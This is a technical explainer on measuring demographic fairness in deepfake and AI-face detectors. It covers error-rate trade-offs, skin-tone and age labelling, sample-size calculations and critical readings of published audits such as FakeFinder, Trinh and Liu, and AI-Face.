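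A detector with equal error rates in two groups can still have unequal precision if fakes are more common in one group. Suppose it flags 5% of real images and catches 90% of fakes in both groups, so the gaps in true and false positive rates are zero. If 1% of the first group's images are fake, then out of 10,000 images it flags 90 of the 100 fakes and 495 of the 9,900 real ones. Its precision is 15%, so most of the images it flags are real. If 10% of the second group's images are fake, it flags 900 fakes and 450 real images out of 10,000, and its precision is 67%.

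This conflict became well known through COMPAS, a program that scores how likely US defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the program wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk far more often than white ones. Its maker replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the relation that makes both statements possible. With p again as the share of positives, in this case fakes:

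FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × TPR.

Two groups with the same precision and true positive rate but different values of p must have different false positive rates. To raise the first group's precision to 67% while still catching 90% of its fakes, the detector could flag only 0.45% of that group's real images, one eleventh of the second group's rate.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, before anyone applies a threshold. They set three conditions. Scores should be calibrated in each group, so that 70% of the images that score 0.7 are fake. The average score of real images should be the same in every group, and so should the average score of fakes. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its share of fakes, p. If its real images score x on average and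 its fakes score y, then (1 − p)x + py = p. For any given x and y, only one value of p solves this equation, unless x is 0 and y is 1. Two groups with different shares of fakes can therefore meet all three conditions only if the detector is perfect.

Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, replied that calibration applies to scores while equal error rates apply to verdicts. Under certain conditions, scores that are calibrated in each group can yield equal error rates at a shared threshold. Equal error rates can still conflict with equal precision, however, because precision also concerns verdicts. Bell and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, allowed small departures from equality and found many models that nearly met the conflicting conditions together. That helps when the groups' shares of fakes are similar. In the example above, a tolerance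 of five points would accept false positive rates of 0.45% and 5% as equal, although one is eleven times the other.

Others question whether all the conditions are worth meeting. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) objected that a group's error rates depend partly on how hard its cases are. If forgers used a cruder generator for one group's fakes, the detector would catch more of them without treating that group's members any differently. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) argued that error rates are a better guide to fairness than precision, because they bear on how people are treated, while precision bears on what people should believe about a verdict.

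Which of a detector's error measures to compare across groups depends on who needs the comparison. For someone who uploads a real picture, the relevant measure is the false positive rate, the chance that the detector flags a real picture as fake. A fact-checker who sees a flag needs the precision, the share of flagged images that are fake. An audit can serve both by reporting each group's true and false positive rates, then calculating precision for the share of fakes that the user expects.

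### A perfect fairness score for calling everything fake

A competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025 showed how easily a gap measure can be gamed. Entrants built detectors of AI-generated faces, and the organisers compared their errors across six groups defined by gender and skin tone. Under the rules described by Hu, Wang and colleagues in *The Competition of Fairness in AI Face Detection*, the organisers would rank entries on demographic parity, max equalized odds, equal odds and the accuracy gap, then average the four ranks. Only entries that beat a baseline detector on overall performance, such as AUC, would count.

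The top two teams got near-perfect fairness scores by calling every image fake, according to TranSpread's *Fairness or folly?* (2026), a press release on the results. At the fixed threshold of 0.5, their accuracy was 50% and their false positive rate 100%. Such a detector has true and false positive rates of 100% in every group, so the gaps in both rates are zero, as is the demographic parity gap. The accuracy gap is also zero if each group has the same share of fakes.

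An AUC requirement does not exclude such an entry, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a team halved every score and added 0.5, the AUC would stay the same, but every score above zero would then exceed the threshold. It is unclear whether either team did this deliberately. The top-ranked entry scored several altered copies of each image and kept the highest score, which also tends to push verdicts towards "fake".

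*The Competition of Fairness in AI-generated Face Detection* (Hu, 2026) attributes the top-ranked entry's strong fairness improvements to careful selection of training data, a combination of several networks and the scoring of altered copies of images. It also warns that fixed thresholds allow trivial solutions, which weakens the case for those techniques. A detector that flags every image shows no difference in error between groups, so its fairness score at that threshold is no evidence that any of the techniques works.

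Worst-group accuracy would have been about 50%, which would have exposed the trick, but only because the scored test apparently had as many real images as fakes. The collection the organisers had described for testing held roughly 9,500 real images and 208,900 generated ones, so calling every image in it fake would be right 96% of the time. A safer method is to choose the threshold so that the overall false positive rate is, say, 1%, and compare the groups there. The organisers recommend that teams report several combinations of fairness and performance instead of one. Reporting each group's error rates beside the gap also shows whether a detector has equalised its groups by performing worse on all of them.

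### When "false negative" means a real video

Some papers swap the usual meanings of "false positive" and "false negative". *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (2021), which introduced the *Casual Conversations* dataset of videos of paid participants, tested the five winning entries of the DeepFake Detection Challenge. In its figure captions, a "false negative" is a genuine video that every entry labelled as fake, and a "false positive" is a manipulated video that every entry labelled as real. Most later work uses the opposite definitions, including that of Ju and colleagues and Lin and colleagues, who code fakes as 1 and real images as 0.

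The paper reports that the false negatives were mostly people with darker skin, but it uses "false negative" to mean a genuine video wrongly flagged as fake. A reader who assumes the usual definition would conclude that detectors let through fakes of dark-skinned people and might recommend a lower threshold, which would make the detectors flag genuine videos of them even more often.

Making real images the positive class instead of fake ones does not change max equalized odds, the sum of the two gaps, the accuracy gap or the demographic parity gap, because each treats the two classes alike. It does change the summed false positive deviation, which then adds up deviations in missed fakes and rises from 7 points to 17 in the table of three groups. Precision also changes, from the share of flagged images that are fake to the share of passed images that are real.

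Auditors of identity checks may meet a third set of terms, from ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing whether face-recognition systems can be fooled. It calls the rejection of a genuine person a "bona fide" classification error and the acceptance of an impostor an "attack" classification error. Neither term depends on which class counts as positive. If a paper does not define its terms, its results on a test set of only real images can show which error a term refers to, because every error on that set is a real image called fake.

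## Building the test set: labelling people and collecting enough images

Comparing a detector's error rates across groups requires assigning each person to a group. Poor assignments can produce a false gap between groups or hide a real one. The same can happen if the groups' photographs differ in more than who they show, or if the sample is too small to distinguish a real gap from chance.

### Race or skin tone

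Many audits, including Trinh and Liu's in 2021, sort faces by race. Anti-discrimination law also uses racial categories, which makes the results easier to act on. But these categories are social conventions that vary over time and between countries. According to an NDU Press article (2025), algorithms built on US categories may hide important differences within and between foreign populations.

Skin tone is a physical property, so it suits an auditor who suspects that detectors fail on dark skin because dark skin reflects less light. It does not replace race as a label, because many Asian and white women have similar skin tones. An audit by tone alone could have missed the high false positive rate that Trinh and Liu found for Asian women.

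### The Fitzpatrick and Monk scales

The Fitzpatrick scale began in 1975 as a way for doctors to choose doses of ultraviolet light for white patients. It had four types, defined by how easily skin burns and tans, and a 1988 revision added two for darker skin. *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* points out that three of the six types cover white skin, two cover brown skin and only one covers black skin. Determining someone's type properly requires asking them about sunburn. Raters who have only a photograph cannot do this, so the "Fitzpatrick type" they record is a guess about skin colour.

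Even the proper method, asking people for their own Fitzpatrick type, is a poor guide to skin colour. In *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*, Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021) measured the faces of 345 people with a colormeter, a hand-held device that lights a small patch of skin and records its colour. Each person also chose their own Fitzpatrick type. The type explained 48% of the variation in measured lightness, while dividing people into Black and white explained 72%.

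The Monk scale, by the Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk, has ten shades that a rater matches by eye. It offers more choice at the dark end but is less accurate at the light end. Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024), in *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, asked about 1,750 people to rate their own skin and compared the answers with colormeter readings. Only three of the ten Monk shades came reasonably close to the measured skin of the people who chose them, and all three were in the darker half. Their own ten-shade scale, built from 2,517 skin measurements, did better. *A Lightweight Differentiable Method for Real-Time Skin Rendering and Digitization* (2026) adds that the Monk reference colours were defined under uncalibrated light. Even so, the Monk scale is often the practical choice because several large image collections already use it.

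### Labels from the person or from raters

People know their own age and gender, so asking them is the best way to get those labels. Asking works less well for skin tone. In Cook and colleagues' study, white participants rated themselves more than one Monk shade lighter than Black participants with equally light skin did. Showing the scale on a white background instead of a grey one made the average answer 0.7 of a shade lighter.

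In *Skin Tone in the Wild* (Matias, Lobo and colleagues, 2026), several people labelled the same 1,000 faces on the Monk scale. Two raters chose the same shade 38.8% of the time and came within one shade of each other 88% of the time. A single label therefore identifies a shade only to within roughly one step, and an audit that treats shades 5 and 6 as separate groups is partly comparing raters' guesses. *Skin Deep* (2023) found that agreement between raters also depended on whether the scale ran from light to dark or from dark to light.

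Where raters live also affects how they label skin tone. In *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) asked professional photographers in India and the United States to rate the same portraits. For one subject, the Indian photographers mostly chose shades 3 to 5 and the Americans 5 to 7. The team then collected 25 ratings per picture from trained raters in five countries. The median was within one shade of Monk's own judgement for 18 of the 19 people photographed. For difficult pictures, the team recommends ten ratings, two from each of five regions, instead of the usual three.

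Adding raters does not remove a bias they share. Cook and colleagues also had 1,523 people rate photographs of eight subjects. Raters placed Black subjects about two Monk shades darker than white subjects of the same measured lightness, whatever the rater's own race. The size of this effect is uncertain because there were only eight subjects. The raters allowed well for differences between cameras. One camera's pictures were 21.7 units darker than another's on a 0-to-100 lightness scale, but the Monk ratings moved by the equivalent of only 2.4 units.

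Auditors also have to decide what to do when raters can't tell what someone's skin tone is. Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023) let each of three raters for FACET, a collection of 32,000 images, choose a range of neighbouring shades or mark the skin tone as impossible to determine. The labels for 37% of the people include "unknown". If most of those people are in dark or blurred pictures, leaving them out removes the photographs on which a detector is most likely to fail. The raters also labelled the lighting on each person, so an auditor can check whether these people are mostly in dark pictures.

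### How a dim photograph becomes a dark face

The Casual Conversations and AI-Face collections labelled skin tone in very different ways. For Casual Conversations, researchers at Facebook paid 3,011 adults in five US cities to record about 15 short videos each and give their own age and gender. Eight raters then judged each person's Fitzpatrick skin type from frames of several videos in different lighting. An unsure rater's vote counted as half, and the type with the most votes became the label. Separate labels mark the dark videos, so one person can appear in both dark and bright videos with the same skin type.

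AI-Face has too many images for raters to label, so Lin and colleagues used software that finds the face, masks out the eyes and mouth, and sorts the remaining pixels into three clusters by colour. It takes the average colour of the largest cluster and assigns the Monk shade whose red, green and blue values are closest to that average. The software labels each picture independently of the others.

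The colour of a pixel depends on the skin and on the light that falls on it, and this method has no way to separate the two. Suppose that a face exactly matches Monk shade 5 in good light, with values of 215 red, 189 green and 150 blue out of 255. If the light halves and the camera does not compensate, the stored values fall by about a quarter, because image files do not store brightness in direct proportion to light. The same face then gets a different label at each light level:

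| Light on the face | Red, green, blue | Nearest Monk shade |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 215, 189, 150 | 5 |
| Half | 158, 138, 109 | 6 |
| A quarter | 115, 100, 78 | 7 |
| An eighth | 82, 71, 55 | 8 |

Phones usually brighten a dim scene, so the shift is often smaller than this, but cameras differ in how much they brighten. Howard and colleagues photographed people in one room with standard office lighting, using many cameras on different days. On average, the same person's face was 38 or 39 units lighter in the lightest picture than in the darkest, while the average difference between Black and white participants was 13 units. Software can measure skin tone from photographs taken with one camera against a neutral grey background, and those measurements correlated at 0.92 with the colormeter readings. For the uncontrolled mix of cameras and days, the correlation was 0.45.

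Schumann and colleagues tested the nearest-colour method on the people whose shades Monk had assigned. It gave wrong shades even when they outlined patches of bare skin by hand, and they advise against it. On Matias and colleagues' collection, a published colour-matching tool found the right shade 12% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

Suppose a detector wrongly flags dim photographs more often, whoever is in them. Labelling skin tone by software would put many dim pictures of light-skinned people in the dark-skinned groups, so those groups would show a higher false positive rate even if skin tone had no effect. Mislabelling could also hide a real effect of skin tone by putting bright pictures of dark-skinned people in the light-skinned groups.

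Mislabelled skin tone can also make race look like the cause of differences in scores. Howard and colleagues simulated face-matching scores that depended on skin lightness, age and gender but not on race, then fitted statistical models and checked which factors they included. When lightness came from colormeter readings, 97% of the models included lightness and 17% wrongly included race. When it came from the uncontrolled photographs, 29% included lightness and nearly all included race.

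AI-Face may have this problem. Two thirds of its images fall into shades 5 and 6, and less than 1% into shades 1 to 3. When Matias and colleagues labelled several widely used face collections with a neural network that judges the whole picture, they instead found a skew towards light skin. The collections are different, so the comparison is only suggestive. Lin and colleagues had people check samples of the gender and age labels but not the skin-tone labels.

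### Age bands

Auditors also group ages differently. *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* uses 18–30, 31–45 and 46–85, FACET uses under 25, 25–65 and over 65, and AI-Face uses five bands, from 0–14 up to 65 and over. A 50-year-old and an 80-year-old are in the same group in the first scheme but in different groups in the other two, and the first excludes children. If two audits report different results for older people, an auditor should first check whether they cover the same ages.

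The datasets also get their age labels in different ways. Participants in Casual Conversations gave their real ages, while raters guessed the ages in FACET. For most of AI-Face, software predicted the ages after training on photographs of people with IMDb and Wikipedia profiles, who are mostly public figures and may look young for their age. Auditors should record exact ages where they can and group them afterwards.

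### Labels for a face that belongs to nobody

A generated face has no birth date or skin to measure, so its age and skin tone can only mean how old or how dark it looks to people. Schumann and colleagues distinguish between auditing how a system treats people according to who they are and auditing how it performs on people who look a certain way. Both kinds of audit make sense for false positives, because every real photograph shows an actual person, but only the second makes sense for wholly synthetic fakes.

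Labelling the real images by self-report and the fakes by raters would therefore compare two differently defined groups under one name. It is safer to have the same raters label both, without telling them which are fake, and to keep the self-reports of real people as a second label. The prompt is a poor substitute for raters' labels, because a generator asked for a 70-year-old may draw someone who looks 50.

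A face swap puts one person's face on another person's head and body, so the image could be labelled by either person's group. Swapping only within a group solves this problem because both people have the same label. It also reduces colour mismatches, such as a light face on a dark-skinned head, which can leave a more visible seam. With such mismatches, the detector may catch more of that group's fakes because they are badly made.

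### Matching the images

The real and fake pictures in a test set should differ only in whether they are real, and pictures of different groups should differ only in the people shown. Existing collections seldom meet either condition. Matias and colleagues gathered faces from several public collections to cover all ten shades of the Monk skin tone scale. Most of the people with the darkest skin came from one collection, CASIA Face Africa, while two others supplied mainly shades 3 and 4. An auditor who used these pictures to compare a detector's false positives across skin tones would be comparing collections, with their different cameras and file settings, as much as skin tones.

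The best remedy is to make the fakes from the real photographs. The auditor chooses real pictures for every group from the same sources, then runs the same generators and face-swap programs on each group's pictures in the same proportions. Finally, the auditor crops and resizes every picture, real or fake, in the same way and saves it in the same format at the same quality. Without this last step, the real pictures might be JPEG files from cameras and the fakes PNG files from a generator, and a detector could separate them by format alone. The quality setting should match that of the pictures users will upload.

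If the groups' pictures cannot be matched exactly, the auditor can at least record each picture's source, format, pixel size and lighting, and compare the groups on these before comparing their error rates.

### Setting the threshold on other people's pictures

If users cannot change a detector's threshold, the audit should use the threshold they are given. Otherwise the auditor has to choose one, for example so that the detector flags 1% of real images, and should do so using images outside the test set. A threshold fitted to the test images will flag exactly 1% of the real images in that set but may flag a different share of new real images. Even with separate data, a threshold set on 1,000 real images depends on the ten highest scores, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%.

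The training and test sets must also contain different people. Matias and colleagues trained a colour-based classifier of skin tone. Its accuracy was 89%, averaged over the ten shades, on new pictures of the people it was trained on, but 17% on people it had never seen. The classifier had learned to recognise individuals or their backgrounds. A deepfake detector tested on people from its training data can appear accurate for the same reason.

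### How many images are enough

Suppose that a detector flags 1% of real images in one group and 2% in another, and that the auditor tests n real images from each. An observed rate p varies from sample to sample with a variance of p(1 − p)/n, so the variance of the gap between the two groups is

(0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / n = 0.0295 / n.

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in the gap. By convention, a gap is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, because chance alone would produce such a gap only one time in twenty. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed one would fall short about half the time. To detect it four times in five, known as 80% power, the true gap must be larger by another 0.84 standard errors, or 2.80 in total. The gap here is 0.01, so

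0.01 = 2.80 × √(0.0295 / n), which gives n = 0.0295 × (2.80 / 0.01)² ≈ 2,300.

With 2,300 real images per group, the auditor would expect about 23 false positives in one and 46 in the other. The same formula gives the number of fakes needed to compare false negative rates. Smaller rates need far more images, even when one is still double the other:

| Error rates in the two groups | Images needed per group |
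|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |

Extra images of the larger group do not help much. Even with unlimited images of the group with a 1% error rate, the auditor would need about 1,500 images of the group with a 2% error rate.

Dividing people into more groups multiplies the total. Three bands of skin tone, two genders and three age bands make 18 intersectional groups, which need 41,400 real images at 2,300 each. Comparing every pair of the ten Monk shades means 45 tests, and at the 5% level about two would look significant by chance even if the detector's error rate were the same for every shade. Dividing the 5% threshold by 45 corrects for this but raises the requirement to about 5,000 real images per shade.

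A count of zero errors is also weak evidence. A detector that makes no errors on 100 independent images could still have a true error rate of up to about 3%, because at that rate it would have a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of making none. The 95% upper limit on the error rate after n images without an error is roughly 3/n.

### Several pictures of one person

These calculations assume that each image is independent of the others. Ten photographs of one woman are not independent, because whatever makes the detector flag one, such as her make-up or her camera, probably affects the rest. If ρ is the correlation between verdicts on two pictures of the same person, and each person has m pictures, the variance of the estimate is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 230 people, ten images of each and a ρ of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so the 2,300 images carry as much information as about 620 independent ones.

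Auditors do not need to know ρ to get an honest confidence interval, the range of gaps compatible with the data. They can use a bootstrap that resamples people instead of pictures:

1. Draw people at random from each group, with replacement, until the sample has as many people as the group did. Some people will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Include all the pictures of each person drawn, real and fake.
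3. Compute each group's error rates and the gap.
4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the gaps is the confidence interval.

Howard and colleagues resampled their 345 participants this way in their simulation. For generated faces that don't depict a real person, the auditor can resample prompts or source photographs instead.

The bootstrap fails when a group has no errors, because every resample also has none and the interval shrinks to zero. The auditor then has to use the rule for zero errors, counting people rather than images. If 100 error-free images show only ten people, and the detector treats all of a person's pictures alike, the true error rate could be as high as 26%.

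### A ratio of 6.4 and a division by zero

An audit of FakeFinder shows how these problems combine. IQT Labs built FakeFinder from six published detectors and audited it between July and September 2021. The lab is part of In-Q-Tel, a US firm that invests in technology for the intelligence agencies. Patrick Hall and Andrew Burt's law firm, BNH.AI, ran the bias tests on two of the six detectors. Hall and Burt presented the results in *Do Deepfakes Discriminate?* at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia in 2022, and IQT published its own account, by Brennen and Ashley, in *AI Assurance*. Both describe the same audit, though they can sometimes be mistaken for reports of separate ones.

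The videos came from the preview set of the DeepFake Detection Challenge, which had no demographic labels. IQT's staff labelled the people in a small subset by eye as white, Black, East Asian or South Asian, and as male or female. For face swaps, they were unsure whether to label the face or the body, so they tested one detector both ways and got similar results.

Hall and Burt's slides compare each group's error rates with those for white faces. The false positive ratio was 6.438 for East Asian faces and zero for Black and South Asian faces. Both accounts highlight the East Asian figure, as 644% of the rate for white faces. The ratio for women compared with men came out as a division-by-zero error in the spreadsheet, because the detector had flagged no real videos of men.

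The slides do not give the rates themselves, but the other ratios reveal them. The detector passed every real video of Black people, and this was 1.005 times the share it passed for white people, so it passed 99.5% of theirs. The same reasoning works for the fakes:

| Group | False positive rate | False negative rate | Share of videos flagged, relative to white |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.5% | 2.0% | 1 |
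| East Asian | 3.2% | 0.8% | 1.004 |
| Black | 0% | 6.8% | 0.821 |
| South Asian | 0% | 0% | 0.694 |

A rate of 0.5% is one false positive in 200 real videos. If the detector made only one such mistake on white faces, a second would have cut the ratio from 6.4 to 3.2. The rates of zero are no more reliable, since the true rate could be several per cent in a small group with no observed errors.

The auditors applied the four-fifths rule to the measure in the last column. South Asian faces failed at 0.694, although the detector made no mistakes on them. This is possible only if the proportion of fakes was about a third lower among the South Asian videos than among the white ones, so the failure reflected the make-up of the test set. Brennen and Ashley suspected there were too few South Asian examples. Black faces passed at 0.821, although the detector missed fakes of Black people more than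 three times as often as fakes of white people.

The table that Brennen and Ashley published for this detector also came from videos it had been trained on, where its scores for the fakes it caught differed little between groups. On videos it had not been trained on, those scores differed by about 11% between white and Black faces, and by about as much between men and women.

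## What audits have found by skin tone and race

The FakeFinder audit found too few mistakes to show which groups its detector performed worst on. Two other audits from 2021 found many more, and they were the only earlier benchmarks that Lin and colleagues listed as having examined fairness in their comparison for AI-Face. The older audits mostly found that detectors were most accurate on real faces that were white or light-skinned, but in AI-Face most detectors wrongly flagged light-skinned faces as fake more often than dark-skinned ones.

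### Eight groups and five detectors

Trinh and Liu audited five detectors built on three designs: MesoInception4, a small network that looks for medium-scale flaws; Xception; and Face X-ray, which looks for the seam where software has blended one face into another. They trained all five on FaceForensics++. Face X-ray and second versions of MesoInception4 and Xception also learned from millions of extra fakes, which software made by blending pairs of faces with similar proportions.

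The real test faces came from two public collections with race labels, RFW and UTKFace. Trinh and Liu made the test fakes by blending UTKFace faces of the same race and gender, so that each fake belonged to a single group. The table gives the percentage of real faces that each detector wrongly flagged as fake.

| Group | MesoInception4 | Xception | MesoInception4, extra fakes | Xception, extra fakes | Face X-ray, extra fakes |
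|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 30.7 | 27.6 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 12.1 |
| White women | 39.4 | 27.2 | 19.0 | 10.9 | 11.5 |
| African men | 33.5 | 38.2 | 11.6 | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| African women | 41.6 | 40.3 | 15.3 | 13.3 | 15.0 |
| Asian men | 33.3 | 30.4 | 13.8 | 10.5 | 15.1 |
| Asian women | 40.9 | 28.7 | 26.4 | 22.4 | 18.9 |
| Indian men | 36.9 | 32.1 | 12.3 | 7.4 | 16.3 |
| Indian women | 49.4 | 31.0 | 20.0 | 13.5 | 16.3 |

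White men or white women had the lowest rate in every column. Asian women had the highest for all three detectors that learned from the extra fakes. The first two columns deserve less weight because those detectors performed poorly, with AUCs of 0.61 and 0.81, against 0.96 and 0.95 for the last two.

The opposite error, missing a fake, was most common for African men in four of the five detectors. The best detector, Xception with extra fakes, missed 15.4% of fakes showing African men, compared with 10.2% for white men and 7.0% for Indian women. Only the plain Xception differed, missing fakes of white women most often.

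Some other figures in the published table can't be right. An overall false positive rate has to lie between the rates for men and women, but for four of the five detectors it does not. MesoInception4's overall rate is 37.4%, but its rates are 20.0% for men and 22.5% for women, both lower than its rate in any of the eight groups. The group rates look more reliable, since each race's published rate lies between the rates for its men and its women.

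Trinh and Liu define "error rate" as one minus precision, but the 9.9% they report for the best detector is one minus its accuracy. Its precision is 95.2%, so its error rate by their definition would be 4.8%. The difference matters because accuracy depends on the mix of real and fake images, which varied greatly between groups. The published rates imply about 11 fakes for every real face of an African woman, but only 1.4 for every real face of an African man.

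The data contain 11 fakes for every real face, so false positives barely affect the error rate. This affects the paper's headline finding, that error rates differ by up to 10.7 percentage points between groups. That gap is between white women, at 31.3%, and African women, at 20.6%, both with the plain Xception detector. African women appear to be the best-served group, although this detector wrongly flagged their real faces more often than any other group's.

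The same imbalance can reverse a comparison between races. MesoInception4 flagged real African men more often than white men, and real African women more often than white women, yet overall it flagged 34.4% of real African faces and 35.0% of real white ones. This happened because it flagged women more often than men, and women made up only about one in nine of the real African faces, compared with half of the white ones. When men are compared with men and women with women, the five detectors flagged real African faces more often than white ones in nine of the ten comparisons.

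### Skin type in the DeepFake Detection Challenge

The other 2021 audit covered the five winners of the DeepFake Detection Challenge, a contest run by Facebook. *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* matched 4,945 of the contest's test videos, almost half of the hidden test set, to people in Casual Conversations whose skin types had been labelled by raters. The winning detector wrongly flagged 246 real videos as fake. People with types V and VI, the two darkest, made up about a third of the participants but appeared in 48% of those videos. For the other four detectors, the share was between 42% and 50%. People with these skin types also appeared in exactly half of the 38 real videos that all five detectors flagged.

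These figures are shares of the errors, not error rates. The table doesn't give the number of real videos for each skin type, which is needed to calculate a false positive rate. If a third of the matched real videos showed people with types V and VI, the winner flagged those videos about 1.8 times as often as the rest. If 40% did, the ratio is about 1.4. The 246 errors may also come from far fewer people, since each participant recorded many videos.

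Log-loss, one of two other measures in the audit that avoid part of this problem, penalises a detector for being confidently wrong. The paper reports that it rises dramatically for every detector on darker skin, and the contest winner's log-loss does rise from 0.147 on type I to 0.265 on type VI. But the detector from the team The Medics had a worse log-loss on type III (0.226) than on type VI (0.219), and a better one on type V (0.202) than on type II (0.218).

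The other measure is weighted precision, which counts each false positive many times. All five detectors did worst on type VI and second worst on type V. They all did better on type IV than on types II and III, though, so performance did not decline steadily as skin got darker. Like ordinary precision, this measure depends on how many of each group's videos were fake. The audit is good evidence that these five detectors struggled with the darkest skin, but it does not show how large the gap was.

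### Light-skinned faces in AI-Face

Lin and colleagues trained 12 detectors on 80% of the AI-Face dataset and tested them on the rest, grouping faces by skin tone as light (Monk shades 1 to 3), medium (4 to 6) or dark (7 to 10). The largest gap between groups, measured by max equalized odds, ranged from 2.6 percentage points for UnivFD to 19.9 for F3Net, which looks for traces in an image's frequency spectrum. F3Net wrongly flagged 30.7% of real faces in the light group and 10.8% in the dark group. UnivFD's gap was instead in the share of fakes it caught, which was 98.3% in the medium group and 95.7% in the dark group.

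Lin and colleagues say that detectors more often mistake lighter faces for fakes. The rates for the separate groups support this for 11 of the 12 detectors. Six of them illustrate the range:

| Detector | Real light faces flagged | Real medium faces flagged | Real dark faces flagged | Light fakes missed | Medium fakes missed | Dark fakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 18.4% | 14.7% | 9.5% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
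| EfficientB4 | 21.3% | 17.2% | 25.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| F3Net | 30.7% | 16.5% | 10.8% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| SRM | 22.3% | 17.5% | 12.3% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| UnivFD | 20.1% | 19.0% | 17.6% | 2.4% | 1.7% | 4.3% |
| PG-FDD | 15.3% | 12.1% | 8.8% | 1.4% | 1.2% | 2.6% |

EfficientB4, a general-purpose image classifier, is the exception, and its disadvantage for dark skin affects only women. It wrongly flagged 33.0% of real dark-skinned women and 20.7% of real dark-skinned men, almost the same as its rate for light-skinned men.

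Missed fakes followed the opposite pattern. Eleven of the 12 detectors missed fakes of dark-skinned people more often than those of anyone else. In general, the detectors leaned towards labelling dark faces "real", which led to fewer false flags on genuine pictures but let more fakes through.

The result for light skin is uncertain because the test included only about 700 real light-skinned faces, judging by the published rates. At a false positive rate of 20%, chance alone could move that rate by about 3 points either way, even if every picture showed a different person. UnivFD's difference of 2.5 points between light and dark real faces could therefore be noise, but F3Net's difference of 20 points is too large to be explained by chance.

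The skin-tone labels are a bigger worry, because the software that assigned them can mistake a brightly lit face for a light-skinned one.

The size of the gap also varies with the training images used, so a single published figure is only a rough estimate even for the detector tested. Xception's gap across skin tones was 8.8 points after training on all the images and 15.5 after training on a random 80% of them. PG-FDD's gap was 6.5 points with all the images and 14.0 with a random 20%.

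### Small gaps in AUC

AUC would have hidden some of these differences. SRM, which examines fine image noise, separated real from fake slightly better on light faces (an AUC of 0.987) than on dark ones (0.980). But it wrongly flagged real light faces almost twice as often as real dark ones, because it gave them higher scores and the same threshold applied to all faces.

This limits what we can learn from the newest audit. *BabelFake* (Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach, 2026) recorded 496 paid participants at home on their own webcams, each speaking one of five languages. It turned these recordings into about 380,000 fake clips using 11 video methods, nearly all from 2025 or 2026, and four voice cloners. It compared the AUC of published detectors between women and men, and between white and non-white participants. Most gaps were below 4 points on a scale where 100 is perfect.

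The largest gap, 6.4 points, was for SpeechForensics, which checks whether lip movements match the sound. It scored 81.1 on white participants and 74.7 on the others. For the (B)RAVEn family, the gaps depended on which deepfake collection the detectors were trained on. They were below 1.6 points with DeepSpeak, but were larger with MAVOS-DD and consistently favoured women and white people.

The category "non-white" combines people for whom a detector's error rates might be very different. About 11% of all participants described themselves as mixed, 9% as Black and 4% as Asian. If the test set, which contains a fifth of the participants, has the same proportions, it includes about 28 non-white people, nine of them Black. One or two people with unusual cameras could change the result, and a gap that affected only Black participants might not show up in the average.

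The way Segna and colleagues paired faces may also have made some fakes easier to detect. Their software matched participants by language, sex, age band and ethnicity, and when it found no match, it dropped the ethnicity requirement first. Each language had only three or four Asian participants, spread over two sexes and three age bands, so many of them must have been paired with someone of another ethnicity. If swaps between ethnicities left more visible seams, they would raise a detector's AUC for non-white participants and hide part of a real disadvantage.

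A detector with an AUC of 0.99 for one group and 0.98 for another could still catch very different shares of the two groups' fakes at a threshold that a platform would use. *TalkingHeadBench* (Xiong, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tested seven detectors on 2,994 fake videos of people talking, after curators had removed more than 60% of the original fakes for obvious flaws. On one generator's videos, the detector DeepFake-Adapter had an AUC of 0.99, but it caught 58% of the fakes at a false positive rate of 1% and only 6% at a rate of 0.1%.

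Xiong and colleagues also mention notable disparities by race and age and minimal gender bias. Their summary gives no figures and does not make clear whether the disparities are in the detectors' errors or in the make-up of the videos.

### Gender within skin-tone groups

The most consistent result in AI-Face is that all 12 detectors wrongly flagged real women's faces more often than real men's, by 3.2 to 6.3 percentage points. The same was true within each of the three skin-tone bands, except for F3Net on light faces, where the rates were practically equal. Of the six groups combining gender and skin tone, light-skinned women had the highest false positive rate for 10 detectors, and dark-skinned men had the lowest for 11. The largest gap between these groups was 21.4 points, for F3Net.

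Similar overall error rates can hide a difference in how often detectors flag real faces as fake. Trinh and Liu concluded that all their detectors performed equally on men and women, because the error rates differed by only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points in the better models. Yet their best detector wrongly flagged 14.0% of real faces of women and 7.7% of real faces of men. Its overall error rates were still close because it caught slightly more of the fakes showing women, and the fakes outnumbered the real faces. Within each race, it flagged real faces of women between 1.4 and 2.1 times as often as those of men. Another detector, Face X-ray, did not show this pattern in every race. It flagged real faces of Indian men and women equally often, and those of white women slightly less often than those of white men.

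In the DeepFake Detection Challenge, women appeared in 54% to 60% of the real videos that the five winners wrongly flagged, although they made up about half of the participants. BabelFake found differences in the other direction, such as one detector's AUC of 75.8 for women and 72.2 for men. The two findings are compatible because AUC does not depend on the threshold.

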